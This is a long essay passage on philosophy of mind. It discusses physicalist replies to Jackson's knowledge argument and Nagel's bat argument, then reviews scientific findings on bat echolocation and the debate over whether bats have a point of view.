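Lewis openly explains why he wants the ability reply to be true. If Mary gained information, two possibilities could be physically identical but differ in what experience is like, and he says that to grant this "would be defeat". This gives materialists a motive for accepting the reply, but someone who isn't already a materialist will want to know whether it describes Mary correctly.

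Several critics deny that knowing what an experience is like consists in having certain abilities, as Lewis claims. Earl Conee imagines Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is halfway between burgundy red and fire red. She can now imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does. Conversely, a person with no visual imagination can stare at a green wall and know what seeing green is like. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, denies that the abilities on Lewis's list, singly or together, amount to this knowledge. Memory, for example, can't be necessary, because a person can learn what an experience is like while having it for the first time.

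Lewis might repair the list. A more serious difficulty is that Mary seems to learn something that can be true or false. Brian Loar pointed out that she can reason with it, for example by inferring that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. In Jackson's story, Mary once heard a lecture about whether anyone can know other minds. After seeing her tomato, she remembers it and begins to worry about whether this is really what red is like for other people, or whether she is generalising wildly from one case. She isn't worried about her abilities, which stay the same throughout. If surgeons gave our zoologist a working sonar sense, she might likewise listen to a moth and wonder whether it is like this for the bat. She would know that she could imagine the experience, but she could still be wrong about the bat.

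The abilities also seem to depend on the knowledge. Brie Gertler argues that a person can recognise an experience of red by its feel because she knows what seeing red is like, not the other way round. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* makes the same objection. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson object instead that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is the case. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* argues that Lewis could answer them. Even if he can, the zoologist's worry about the bat remains, and it seems to be about a fact. That fact might be physical, though, and perhaps she could settle it by comparing her new brain tissue with the bat's.

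### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually sided with Lewis and Nemirow, but in 1982 he held that qualia are epiphenomenal. The brain causes them, but they have no effects on anything physical. To the objection that evolution wouldn't produce something useless, he replied that a useless trait can come with a useful one. A polar bear's coat is heavy, which does the bear no good, but a warm coat has to be heavy. He also argued that behaviour can be evidence of qualia that don't cause it, just as a report in *The Times* that Spurs won is evidence that *The Telegraph* reports it too. Neither report causes the other, but both come from the match. Finally, he imagined intelligent sea slugs whose philosophers are sure that their limited science can describe everything. He suggested that we may be like them, so we shouldn't be surprised if we can't see how qualia fit into the world.

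By the late 1990s this no longer satisfied Jackson. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that we remember what seeing red is like because seeing it has left a trace in us. He argues that Mary's whole change from not knowing to knowing has a purely physical explanation. He adds a rule of thumb, that our opinions should not go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. If physical events fully account for Mary's new opinion about red, she should not believe that it concerns something non-physical. The comparison with newspapers doesn't help, because we can rely on one report as evidence of another only after learning how newspapers work, which we do through their effects on us.

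Frank Jackson now thinks that someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce the redness of red. He compares this to motion. If an object's motion is nothing more than its being in different places at different times, we can deduce everything about its motion from a complete record of its positions. Whether motion is nothing more than that depends on what our world is like. He thinks that in our world experience can be deduced too.

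Jackson must then explain why almost everybody thinks that Mary learns a new fact. To learn how one thing relates to others, we usually have to collect information from many places, as when you land in Chicago and want to know whether the weather is typical for the time of year. Jackson suggests that a sensation gives us this relational information all at once, as quickly as we see that a ball is round, so we mistake it for information about the inner nature of something. Since it obviously isn't about the inner nature of anything physical, we conclude that it must be about something non-physical.

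This depends on representationalism, the view that how an experience feels is a matter of what it represents and how. Applied to the bat, it resembles Sundström's suggestion that there is nothing more to the echo experience than the information it gives the bat about the moth. The argument about causes seems good against qualia that have no effects, which Jackson used to believe in. But it gives us a reason to think that a deduction exists without giving us any of its steps, so a zoologist who accepts the whole postscript is no nearer to deducing what an echo is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* also says it is unclear why Jackson, as a representationalist, needs the ability reply as well. He could simply have denied that Mary learns anything.

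### The acquaintance reply

Conee, who invented Martha, proposed in 1994 that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality, without gaining a fact or an ability. She is like someone who has read every guidebook to Venice and finally goes there. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality of experience means having the experience. Conee's physicalist says that the quality is a physical property of the brain process. In her room, Mary already knew all about this property, even which things produce it in other people, but she wasn't acquainted with it because she hadn't had the experience.

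Similarly, the zoologist may know every truth about the property that a bat's experience has when an echo returns from a moth. But she is not acquainted with that property, and never will be unless surgery makes it possible. This seems a natural way to describe her, and it explains why more reading would not help.

"Acquaintance" can mean two things. If it only means having the experience, the reply is true but trivial, because everybody agrees that Mary has a new experience. If it means a kind of knowledge, we need a reason to think that this knowledge includes no facts. McGinn, in *On Not Knowing What it is Like*, thinks we must mean acquaintance when we say that we can't know the nature of a bat's experience, but he finds it mysterious how an experience, by occurring, gives its owner a special knowledge of itself. Gertler adds that a dualist can explain why having an experience is the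 most direct way to know its quality, while a physicalist has no explanation.

Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on Mary shows how someone can be acquainted with colours and still lack factual knowledge about them. Marianna also grows up without seeing colours. Before she goes outside, somebody shows her rooms full of coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but nothing whose colour she has read about, such as bananas or landscapes. She then looks at four slides, which are red, blue, green and yellow. She is now acquainted with all four colours, and she wonders which of them other people see when they look up at a clear sky. She may even guess red. She finds out when she goes outside and looks up. Since she was already acquainted with blue, what she learns must be something other than acquaintance.

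The same could happen with sonar. Suppose a surgeon gives the zoologist four brief sonar experiences without telling her what produces each one in a bat. She is now acquainted with all four, but she still has to ask which one the bat has when it finds a moth. Conee can say that she knew the answer all along in physical terms, because the bat book specifies which brain process a moth produces. He would then have to explain how she could know the answer and still be asking the question.

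### One fact under two concepts

Loar and David Papineau offer such an account. Suppose John is in Amsterdam, but has lost his memory and thinks he is in Venice. He has read that a man named John is in Amsterdam, and believes it, but doesn't realise he is that man. When he recovers, he learns that *he* is in Amsterdam. He has new knowledge, but arguably he has learned no new fact about anyone's location and just knows the old one in a different way.

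Mary, on this view, is in a similar position. In her room she has a physical concept of what goes on in people who see red. When she sees the tomato, she gets a second concept of the same thing, a phenomenal concept, which only the experience can give her. Because the two concepts work so differently, she could not have worked out by reasoning that they pick out the same property. For Loar, a phenomenal concept is an ability to recognise a kind of experience when it occurs, and the experience triggers the concept directly. Papineau at one time compared it to quotation. We can mention a word by writing it between quotation marks, and similarly we can think about a kind of experience by using an example of it, real or imagined.

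The phenomenal-concept reply deals with the question that Lewis and Conee found awkward. *Knowing What It Is Like* describes a tension between two plausible thoughts about what knowing what an experience is like requires, that a person must have had the experience and that she must know the answer to a question. The reply is compatible with both. The zoologist cannot form the concept that a sufficiently clever bat could form, so she cannot have the thought that the bat would express by "it is like *this*". But the bat's thought and a sentence in her book are about the same property. The reply also explains why something seems to be missing from the book, since we can always read the physical description and think that the feeling might still be absent.

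We can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus, because we identify Venus by two different properties, where it appears in the morning and where it appears in the evening. Similarly, if Mary identifies a brain process by its physical properties and also by how it feels, then how it feels seems to be a second property, and perhaps a non-physical one. Smart had already faced this problem with his orange after-image. Loar answers that a phenomenal concept picks out the process without relying on any further property. Philip Goff and others object that when Mary has the experience, she learns something about its nature as well as gaining a new way to refer to it.

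David Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, objects to every version of the reply at once. He notes that each version credits human beings with some special psychological feature, such as concepts that refer directly to brain processes, and uses it to explain why we can't deduce experience from physics. He then asks whether we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us but lacks the feature.

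- If we can, then physics does not explain the feature. The physicalist has closed one gap by opening another.
- If we can't, then every physical duplicate of ours has the feature, even a zombie. But a zombie would not know what seeing red is like, and Mary does once she is out of the room. So the feature is too meagre to explain what she has learned.

Murillo-Lara objects to the second half of Chalmers's argument. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so we should expect them to lack our knowledge, and Chalmers can't use this to show that physicalists have misdescribed our concepts. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* also defends the physicalist. Physicalists can resist the first half too. Some of our thoughts about phenomenal concepts use phenomenal concepts, so physicalists should expect the gap to appear there as well, and can explain it the same way. This reply is consistent,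 but it will reassure only people who already found the explanation convincing.

The dilemma casts doubt on the claim to have explained, in wholly physical terms, why we can't see how the two descriptions fit together. It does not show that the facts about a bat's brain fail to settle what its experience is like, though Chalmers believes they do fail, and *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* calls Jackson's argument "basically sound". A physicalist who gives up the claim to an explanation can still think that the two descriptions are of one thing. Like the man who finds a butterfly in the safe, she then has reason to believe this without understanding how it could be true.

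### From a missing fact to a missing explanation

Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion from the start. In his 1983 paper on the explanatory gap, he compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. The way molecules move and collide explains why a hot pan melts butter and burns a hand. Since this is the sort of thing we mean by heat, the first statement leaves nothing important unexplained. The firing of C-fibres may likewise explain why people pull a burnt hand away and shout. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing we know about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that rather than like a tickle.

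Kripke had used similar considerations to argue that pain is not a brain process. Levine thought they show only that we cannot explain how it could be one. A physicalist can accept everything Jackson says about Mary's surprise and draw a similarly limited conclusion. Mary cannot deduce what red is like from her textbooks, so they do not explain it, but her surprise does not show whether they leave out a fact.

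The gap does make it harder to study experience in other species. If we knew *why* the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could examine a Martian made of different materials and see whether it had whatever matters for pain. As things are, we don't know which similarities to look for. Even if we were sure that a bat's experience of an echo is some process in its auditory cortex, we wouldn't know whether the way the echo feels depends on the timing of the signals, the information they carry, or the kind of cell. Without an explanation, we can't tell how much another bat could differ in these respects and still have the same experience.

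Jackson argued that a physicalist cannot say that only an explanation is missing. In his example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can deduce by reason alone that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H2O does. But we can deduce it if we also know that H2O is the stuff that fills the lakes, looks clear and has hardly any taste. So when we can't deduce one truth from another, the reason may be that we have only part of the physical story. Mary has all of it. If physicalism is true, Jackson says, she should be able to deduce the rest, and if she can't, some fact is missing.

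The example works because we can say what water does, and use this to recognise that H2O is water. Loar would reply that we don't recognise pain by what it does, so we can't deduce "this hurts" from the physical story in the same way. If he is right, physicalism can be true even though the deduction is impossible. Others say that an identity needs no explanation, since it makes no sense to ask why George Orwell was Eric Blair, only why he used two names. But in Orwell's case we can use a birth certificate and a title page to explain how both names came to refer to the same man. As Nagel argued, nobody can give such an explanation for pain and C-fibres without bringing in a second feeling. So even if no fact is missing, his complaint that we do not understand how physicalism could be true still stands.

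### Square circles and flying birds

Nagasawa thinks that the bat argument asks too much of physicalists. On his reconstruction, it begins like this:

1. A creature whose senses are not like a bat's does not have a bat's point of view.
2. A creature without a bat's point of view cannot know what it is like to be a bat.
3. Nagel's senses are not like a bat's.
4. So Nagel cannot know what it is like to be a bat.

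If physicalism implies that Nagel could know what it is like to be a bat by learning all the physical facts, then he would have to do something contradictory, like drawing a square circle. According to the first two premises, only a bat-like creature can know this, and Nagel would have to know it without being like a bat. Aquinas held that an omnipotent God need not be able to do what is contradictory, and Nagasawa extends this allowance to everyone. If the premises are true, even God could not know what it is like to be a bat without being like one, so it seems unreasonable to demand that a human know it.

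Nagasawa argues that the impossible task is to know what it is like to be a bat *while not being like a bat*. Bats can't do this either, which is his answer to the objection that the task is possible because bats manage it. He excuses only failures at tasks that are impossible for everyone. If we excused every failure to do what is impossible for a particular creature, we would have to count Mr McEar as omnipotent, though he is an imaginary creature who by nature can do nothing but scratch his left ear.

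But this restriction seems to bring back the McEar problem. Nobody can scratch his right ear *while being McEar*, so by the same rewording McEar's failure to scratch it is no lack of power. If we refuse to reword McEar's task, we should refuse to reword the zoologist's. Then she fails to know what it is like to be a bat, which bats presumably do know. Gorman made much the same point with the example of the pianist with one hand tied behind his back.

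The second premise is doubtful too. Jackson and Lewis both remark that a person could know what an experience is like without having had it, if the memory trace it would have left were produced artificially. If a human brain could hold the trace that sonar leaves in a bat's, a human could know what sonar is like while remaining human, so there would be no contradiction and the appeal to Aquinas would not apply. Nagasawa also concedes in a note that the argument against physicalism needs only the claim that Nagel *does not* know, and that Jackson's argument uses this weaker claim, so the appeal to Aquinas does not affect Jackson's argument about Mary.

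Whether a person knows something depends partly on the person, so someone can fail to know what an experience is like even if her books leave nothing out. Hadley (2024) makes this point in *A generic model of consciousness* by comparing consciousness to flight. Understanding how a bird flies does not enable us to fly, but it explains why we can't, since we have too little power for our weight. In the same way, a good theory of bat consciousness would explain why we cannot feel what a bat feels, since our bodies differ from a bat's.

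Nagel said that nobody can form a conception of a bat's experience without taking up its point of view, at least roughly. He did not say, as Hadley believes, that anyone who understood a bat's consciousness would have the bat's feelings. The example of the bird is still a fair challenge to Nagel's claim. If we can understand a bird's flight without flying, why must we take up a bat's point of view to understand its experience?

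Nagel can answer that we understand flight because aerodynamics explains it. Once we know how air moves over a wing, we can see why the bird stays up, and no part of its flying is left unexplained. A theory of the bat would have to do the same for its experience. Hadley believes he has such a theory. On his account, a stimulus revives, through memory, bodily states that have accompanied it before, and the body's signals about these states are how the stimulus feels. If one dog always gets dinner when a bell rings and another always gets a beating, they will feel quite different when they hear it. This may well explain why the two dogs feel differently, but it doesn't explain why signals about a racing heart feel like anything. Hadley defines feeling cold as having the bodily state that goes with low temperatures, and Nagel rejected this kind of definition when functionalists offered it.

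The bird example is a good answer to the complaint that a physical theory would not turn us into bats or let us imagine being one. The appeal to Aquinas, if it worked, would answer the same complaint. Neither supplies the explanation that Nagel said was missing.

### What each reply grants and denies

The replies differ in what they imply about *fixing*, *deriving* and *conveying* what an echo is like for a bat, though they can all seem to make the same point, that Mary's ignorance is harmless.

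| Position | Fix | Derive | Convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Mary argument | No | No | No |
| Ability reply | Yes | Yes, since she lacks no information | No, she lacks abilities |
| Jackson's later view | Yes | Yes, in principle | No |
| Acquaintance reply | Yes | Yes, every truth about it | No, she has not met the quality |
| Phenomenal-concept reply | Yes | No, she cannot form the concept | No |
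| Explanatory gap | Probably | No | No |
| Appeal to Aquinas | Leaves open | Leaves open | No, and nobody should expect it |
| Comparison with flight | Yes | Yes, in principle | No |

Nobody in the table thinks a human could have the bat's experience just by reading a book, so physicalists can admit this is impossible without weakening their position. They disagree about whether the reader could *derive* what the echo is like. Lewis and Conee say she could, because they deny that anything she lacks is a truth. That denial is hard to believe when we consider a zoologist who gains a sonar sense and wonders whether it is like this for the bat. Loar and Papineau avoid the problem by accepting that the reader could not derive what the echo is like, but they then have to explain why a fact determined by physics cannot be deduced from physics.

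Howell (2007) argues that the physicalist replies all ultimately rely on acquaintance, and that their defenders concede more than they realise by appealing to it. If Mary has to have an experience before she can fully understand it, then objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of the world, even if every fact is physical or follows necessarily from the physical facts. Howell therefore thinks that Mary's case refutes "objectivism", the view that an objective description could be complete, but is compatible with a kind of physicalism. This is close to Nagel's own conclusion in 1974. It also implies that only certain creatures can fully understand some physical facts. Nagel, who required anything physical to be objective, would not have called those facts physical.

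## What science has found out about the bat's experience

Daniel Dennett thought that Nagel's readers had given up too easily on understanding the bat's experience. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he complained that scientists sometimes cite the essay as if it had proved something every later theory must accept. He read Nagel as claiming that the human mind cannot represent a bat's experience at all, and he flatly denied this. He thought that zoologists and physiologists could find out everything worth knowing about a bat's consciousness.

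Dennett compares the bat with someone in eighteenth-century Leipzig hearing a Bach cantata for the first time. Historians and psychologists can work out a good deal about what this listener expected and what surprised him. To have exactly his experience, we would need to forget most later music and much else, but we can learn about it without doing so. So it doesn't trouble Dennett that a book about bats could not *convey* what sonar is like.

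Dennett suggests a game in which one player says what it is like to be some animal and the other looks for facts that rule the description out. If the first says that Billy the bat perceives an eagle swooping at him with its feathers spread, the second asks how far away the eagle is, because a bat's sonar reaches only a few metres. She also asks whether a bat can tell spread feathers from folded ones by sonar, which would take an experiment to find out. Someone else might imagine that bats suffer from the noise of their own shrieks, until he learns that a muscle shuts down their ears in time with each call. Dennett proposes that if a description survives all such criticism, we should provisionally accept it as a true account of what it is like to be the animal. He thinks we treat one another the same way.

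Philosophers now call the view behind this proposal illusionism. Illusionists think that experiences seem to have private felt qualities that no outside description could capture, but don't really have them. They agree that people with toothache suffer, wince and want it to stop, but deny that the hurting is something further that would remain after we had explained all this. Dennett supports the view with a point from the philosopher Kathleen Akins. Even if a bat's experience did have some private quality, a person could be acquainted with it and still have no idea what the bat can tell apart by sonar or what it does as a result. Such a person would hardly know what it is like to be a bat. This seems right, but it shows only that being acquainted with the quality would not be enough, and people who believe in such qualities can agree.

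The main objection is that zoologists would be studying how bats process information, and much information processing is unconscious. They might discover that a deer cannot be conscious of the difference between orange and green, because its eyes don't register it, but they would not discover what the deer is conscious of, if anything. The research also leaves open the possibility that bats have no conscious experience at all. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes wondered whether bat sonar might resemble blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see.

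Dennett traces this worry to a misleading picture. The biologist Richard Dawkins had compared a bat to police officers with a radar gun, and said that an "on-board computer" in the bat's brain does the calculating. The comparison leads us to expect that a conscious bat would have something in its brain corresponding to the officer who reads the speed off the display. Dennett thinks human brains have no such thing either, so finding only more calculating in a bat's brain doesn't show that the bat isn't conscious. If we could explain a bat's behaviour in the way we explain a person's, he argues, we would have the same grounds for calling it conscious. He adds that consciousness has no sharp boundary, and that a bat's experience must be very limited because, without language, it can't do things like regret an action or wonder what day it is.

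This answers someone who thinks of consciousness as an inner spectator, but Nagel's argument relies only on the claim that a toothache feels like something. If Kripke was right that anything that feels like pain is pain, it is hard to see how that feeling could be an illusion. An illusionist will reply that science can also explain why we are so sure the feeling is real. The research on bats is valuable whoever is right, since Dennett expects it to tell us what it is like to be a bat and Nagel expects it to tell us part of that.

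### What an echo tells a bat

*Looking at Bats* (Salzani, 2022) describes how Lazzaro Spallanzani blinded bats and blocked their ears in the 1790s to find out which sense they used to avoid obstacles in the dark. Other researchers repeated such experiments on hundreds of bats before Griffin and Robert Galambos discovered echolocation around 1940.

In a lecture on bat sonar, Ulanovsky (2016) gives the distance to an object as half the echo's delay multiplied by the speed of sound. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so the echo from a moth one metre away takes 5.8 milliseconds to return, and each further centimetre adds 58 millionths of a second.

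Bats can use differences nearly as small as this. In experiments published in 1973, the neuroscientist James Simmons trained bats of several species to go to the nearer of two targets. They usually chose correctly even when one target was only one to three centimetres nearer, depending on the species. He then replaced the targets with loudspeakers that played the bats' own calls back after a delay, and the bats did about as well. This is good evidence that they were using the delay to judge distance.

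A bat can detect movement from the pitch of its echoes. When it flies towards a tree, it runs into the returning sound waves faster than if it were hovering, so the echo sounds higher than the call. This is the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. The frequency rises by roughly the frequency of the call multiplied by twice the bat's speed and divided by the speed of sound. For a horseshoe bat that flies at 5 metres a second and calls at 83 kHz, about two octaves above the limit of human hearing, the rise is about 2.4 kHz.

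Horseshoe bats cancel the Doppler shift by lowering the pitch of their calls. A bat flying at 5 metres a second calls at about 80.6 kHz, and the echo from ahead returns at 83 kHz. *Precise Doppler shift compensation in the hipposiderid bat, Hipposideros armiger* reports how accurately two bats of a related family do this. The bats flew at up to 4.7 metres a second and adjusted their calls as their speed changed. The echo's frequency typically varied by only 110 Hz, or 0.17%, which is about a thirtieth of a semitone.

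The bat seems to make this effort because of how its ears and brain work. Nobuo Suga and Philip Jen studied the mustached bat, which also cancels the shift, and reported in 1976 that about 30% of its primary auditory cortex deals with a band of frequencies less than 2 kHz wide, around 61 kHz. Physiologists call such an arrangement an acoustic fovea, after the small patch of the retina where human sight is sharpest. These bats adjust their calls to bring echoes into the band, much as we move our eyes to bring a word onto the fovea.

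A horseshoe bat's hearing suits hunting fluttering insects. An insect's wings move towards and away from the bat many times a second, which makes the pitch of the echo waver around the frequency the bat hears best. Ulanovsky describes two main kinds of call. Horseshoe bats hold a steady note for 10 to 40 milliseconds, so the echo from a nearby insect starts to return while they are still calling, and they tell it from the call by its pitch. Many other bats use short sweeps of 0.25 to 5 milliseconds, which generally end before the echo arrives.

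Bats can also distinguish textures. Grunwald, Schörnich and Wiegrebe (2004) played pale spear-nosed bats artificial echoes made of up to 4,000 randomly placed reflections, much like the echo from a tree with thousands of leaves. The bats sorted new echoes by their roughness without further training. This ability could help them tell a conifer from a broad-leaved tree, even though they can't hear the echo of each leaf separately.

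### What a bat attends to

In the dark, a bat learns little about silent objects unless it calls, so researchers can tell from its calls what it is trying to find out. *Echolocating Big Brown Bats, Eptesicus fuscus, Modulate Pulse Intervals* reports on 765 flights by four bats through corridors 100, 70 and 40 centimetres wide. Three of the bats called faster in the narrowest corridor than in the widest, and one of them increased its rate from 33 calls a second to 42. A bat that calls faster gets echoes from the walls more often. But a late echo of one call may arrive after the next call, and the bat could mistake it for an echo of the new call from something close.

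The direction of a bat's calls can also suggest what it is attending to. *Modulation of acoustic navigation behaviour by spatial learning in the echolocating bat* describes Japanese horseshoe bats flying around walls that either let sound through or reflected it. When sound could pass through, the bats often aimed their calls at the walls and seemed to attend to what lay far beyond the walls. When it could not, they aimed at the edges, where new space would open up as they flew on. In an unfamiliar room they often swung their calls from side to side, but as they learned the route they did this less and called more in the direction they were flying.

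*Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain* describes an experiment in which big brown bats flew around obstacles with a small wireless recorder on their heads. The researchers moved the obstacles and released the bats from different places so that the bats could not rely on memory. Single neurons in the midbrain responded to echoes from particular directions and distances. When a bat inspected an object more closely, these neurons became more selective and responded to shorter distances than before.

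Simmons (2018), in *Now What is it like to be a bat?*, suggests how a bat might keep one object in focus. When the bat points its head at a moth, the echo contains the full range of frequencies in the bat's call. Echoes from objects off to the side lack some of these frequencies, which blurs those objects and, Simmons thinks, removes them from the bat's attention. If this is right, we know something fairly specific about how a scene is organised for a bat, even though we can't imagine the scene.

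### How a pipistrelle gets home

A bat's sonar works over short distances and mostly in one direction, like a torch. It was unclear whether a bat could use it to find its way across a landscape. *Place recognition using batlike sonar* (2016) says that bats probably have some sort of mental map, but notes that nobody had shown experimentally that they use one.

For *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), Aya Goldshtein and colleagues caught wild Kuhl's pipistrelles in Israel's Hula Valley, moved them and tracked their flights home. They also interfered with the sight, smell and magnetic sense of some bats. According to the Max Planck Society's announcement, *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (2024), the team moved 76 bats, each weighing about six grams, to points within three kilometres of their roosts. Even with only echolocation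 to guide them, 95% returned within minutes.

The flight paths show that a bat first wandered about, then turned and flew directly towards its roost, as if it had recognised where it was. The researchers built a detailed model of the valley to estimate what the bats would have heard, and found that the bats tended to fly near features with especially varied echoes. They could have used these as landmarks, since a tree sounds quite different from a road. The experiment makes it hard to believe that these bats only react to each echo as it comes. It does not show that a bat can find its way through unfamiliar country, because all the release points were inside the bats' home range.

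For steering, bats may use a simpler cue, the overall flow of echoes past them. A train passenger can similarly judge the train's speed from how fast a hedge rushes past, without following any one leaf. To test whether bats do this with sound, Haron and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic flow velocity manipulations affect the flight velocity of free-ranging pipistrelle bats*, lined four metres of a natural flight path with 8,000 artificial leaves on a conveyor belt. The bats slowed down when the leaves moved towards them and sped up when the leaves moved with them. They slowed by at most 28% of the amount needed to cancel the change in flow, so they must have been using other information too. According to The Debrief, the researchers recorded 181 flights over three nights and analysed 104 of them.

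Small bats also use their eyes. Goldshtein was surprised to find that her pipistrelles navigated better when they could see. *Wild bats hunt insects faster under lit conditions* found that common noctules combined sight with sonar when hunting, and didn't seem to call less in the light. Sight may not help with every task, though. *Daubenton's bats maintain stereotypical echolocation behaviour and a lombard response* found that another species was no quicker at landing on a target in the light than in the dark, even when noise interfered with its sonar. So anyone who tries to imagine a bat's experience should include sight and not assume that it is the same for all bats.

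### Whether the bat has a point of view

Akins was one of the first philosophers to closely examine what this kind of research might reveal about experience. In *A bat without qualities?*, Akins (1993) argues that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal about an alien point of view. She questions the common intuition that science might describe the structure of a bat's experience but must leave out its tone or shading. She asks people who share this intuition to imagine how a messy office looks, and then to take away everything the experience represents, including the papers, their colours and their positions on the desk. She thinks we have no idea how to do this. If we can't separate how an experience feels from what it represents, we can't say that a science of representation must leave the feeling out.

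"What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?", another 1993 essay by Akins, applies this approach to the bat's brain. Dawkins had argued that a bat in effect sees with its ears, because it needs the same kind of internal model of objects in space as we do, and it hardly matters whether the brain builds that model from light or from echoes. Akins thought the physiology suggested something much stranger. A hunting bat searches for an insect, approaches it and catches it, and changes its calls at each stage to get the information it needs next. Many of its neurons respond only to some narrow feature of an echo. At the end of the chase, it has very precise information about the insect's distance and probably little else.

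Akins imagines a tiny pilot in the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who flies the bat by watching dials for range, direction and speed. He doesn't need to know what is out there, because he can follow simple rules, such as turning sharply upwards when a dial shows something large ahead. But a simple control system could do the same job, so the bat doesn't need a pilot. Akins concludes that sonar probably does not present the bat with a world of objects. If it doesn't, the bat has no objects to perceive in a bat-like way, so it may have no point of view.

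Nagel assumed that bats have experience and asked whether a physical theory could capture it. If Akins is right, a bat's sonar experience may be hard to imagine because there is nothing to imagine. Dennett welcomed the idea and wrote in 1993 that there might not be anything it is like to be a bat. Akins was more cautious. She said she could take no stand on the question and found it disappointing how little insight she had gained into the bat's subjective state. She blamed this partly on the immaturity of neuroscience, since researchers could not yet tell, for example, which activity in a group of neurons carries information and which is noise.

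Sean Allen-Hermanson wrote the most detailed reply, *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*. He reconstructs her argument in two steps:

1. Simple control rules explain a bat's behaviour better than representations of objects do.
2. If so, the bat is probably not conscious.

The second step needs a theory of consciousness, because simple behaviour can be accompanied by experience. Griffin pointed out that we feel a sneeze even though it is a reflex. Allen-Hermanson thinks Akins must be assuming that a creature is conscious only if its brain combines information about the world and makes it available for planning and action. He finds that assumption plausible enough, so he concentrates on the first step.

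He objects to the physiological evidence on the grounds that narrowly tuned neurons are common in human brains too. Some respond only to edges, and others to single frequencies. We still see tables and hear tunes because the brain can combine simple signals at a later stage. He also points out that when a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the chase from close range, as if it remembered that there was a moth nearby. A bat that blindly followed a script would have to start its search again, as some snakes do when their prey escapes. The bat's whole sequence takes about half a second, so it would not need much memory to remember the moth.

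Bats do more than hunt. In one experiment, bats changed their calls and flight when a new obstacle appeared in a familiar corridor, then gradually stopped reacting to it, presumably because they had learned it was there. Sighted bats use clumps of trees, fences and rocks to find their way home. In some early experiments, blindfolded bats got home as often as the others, so the experimenters thought sight made no difference to homing. But the zoologist James Layne saw a lost, blindfolded bat meet a sighted one and follow it until both were out of view. If other blindfolded bats had done the same, the comparison could not have shown whether sight helps bats get home.

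Allen-Hermanson also argues, independently of these experiments, that bats with no experience of sonar could still see, feel pain and be hungry. Showing that there is nothing it is like to hear an echo would therefore not show that there is nothing it is like to be a bat. Salzani objects that Akins draws conclusions about bats in general from how one species hunts, when more than a thousand species echolocate and their diets range from nectar to blood. He also thinks that words like "boring" and "myopic" show a prejudice in favour of human sight.

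The later experiments support both sides to some extent. The pipistrelles that adjusted their speed to the moving leaves may have been reacting to a general change in pitch, much as the wingflapper reacts to a dial, without representing any leaf. Akins could therefore be right about part of a bat's flying. But a bat that recognises where it is and turns for home needs some lasting information about places, and Goldshtein's bats got this information through sonar. Bats therefore seem not to be the simple automatons of Akins's first step. This does not prove that they are conscious, because, as Allen-Hermanson observes, a robot with a GPS receiver can also find its way about.

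Akins's comparison between echolocation and sight has held up better. Engineers usually display sonar signals as a picture so that a human operator can see where things are. Simmons wrote in 2024 that bats do not seem to convert echoes entirely into anything like such a picture. The timing of their neurons' responses to each call and echo still directly affects what they perceive. He thinks bats do perceive objects at definite places, but these are auditory objects. So Dawkins may have been right that bats perceive a world of objects, and Akins may have been right that this world is not a less detailed version of the one we see.

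### Griffin, Ristau and Nagel

Griffin was already well known for his work on sonar when he published *The Question of Animal Awareness* in 1976, a few years after his conversations with Nagel. Ristau (2022) recalls in *Revisiting Donald Griffin, founder of cognitive ethology* that the book met with great hostility. Griffin at first avoided campaigning for animal welfare because he feared it would make scientists even less willing to take animal experience seriously. He called his field cognitive ethology, and wanted researchers to study animal minds by watching how animals deal with problems in nature. Veit (2025) thinks this approach still has advantages, as he writes in *Donald Griffin, cognitive ethology, and animal life histories*. In his view, it would be more useful to ask what difficult choices a bat has to make than to ask, as we tend to, what it would be like for *us* to have a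 bat's body.

Griffin came to regard Nagel's essay as an obstacle. According to Salzani, he accused Nagel of "paralytic perfectionism", meaning that scientists would never start if they had to wait until they could know an animal's experience completely. Carolyn Ristau repeats the complaint in *Animal Sentience* (2024), in a précis of her three-volume biography of Griffin. She lists Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science, along with scientists' prejudice against lower animals, among the assumptions that held back the science of animal minds.

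Nagel replied in the same journal, in the commentary "Objective bat phenomenology". He wrote that Ristau "seriously misrepresents" him, because he had never said that a bat's experience was wholly beyond our knowledge. He accepted that Griffin and others had discovered a great deal about the experiences of bats and other animals, despite the limits our biology imposes. He added that these results were exactly the kind he had in mind when he proposed an objective phenomenology.

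Nagel is right about what he wrote in 1974. He allowed that we can form a "schematic conception" of the bat's experience, and research has filled in this outline considerably. But he also wrote that we may never acquire the concepts to understand the specific character of that experience. A zoologist who read only this could reasonably conclude that Nagel was advising her against studying it, so Griffin and Ristau's reading is understandable.

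These results may not amount to an objective phenomenology. Zoologists describe the bat's surroundings, brain and behaviour in terms of delays, frequencies, neurons and flight paths. These descriptions tell us about the bat's experience only if we add a principle that connects them to it, for example that whatever a bat can tell apart also seems different to it. That principle may be true, but none of the experiments tested it.

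### What the findings take for granted

If bats have experience, we can learn quite a lot about it from research. We know many of the differences a bat can detect, including a change of only a centimetre or two in its distance from a moth. Its calls show that it attends to the edges of a solid wall. We can also learn something about what matters to it. Allen-Hermanson mentions bats that choose insects by how fast they beat their wings and get better at it with practice, and vampire bats that remember which companions have shared food with them. Someone who knew all this could make far better guesses about a bat's experience than someone who only pictured hanging upside down in an attic.

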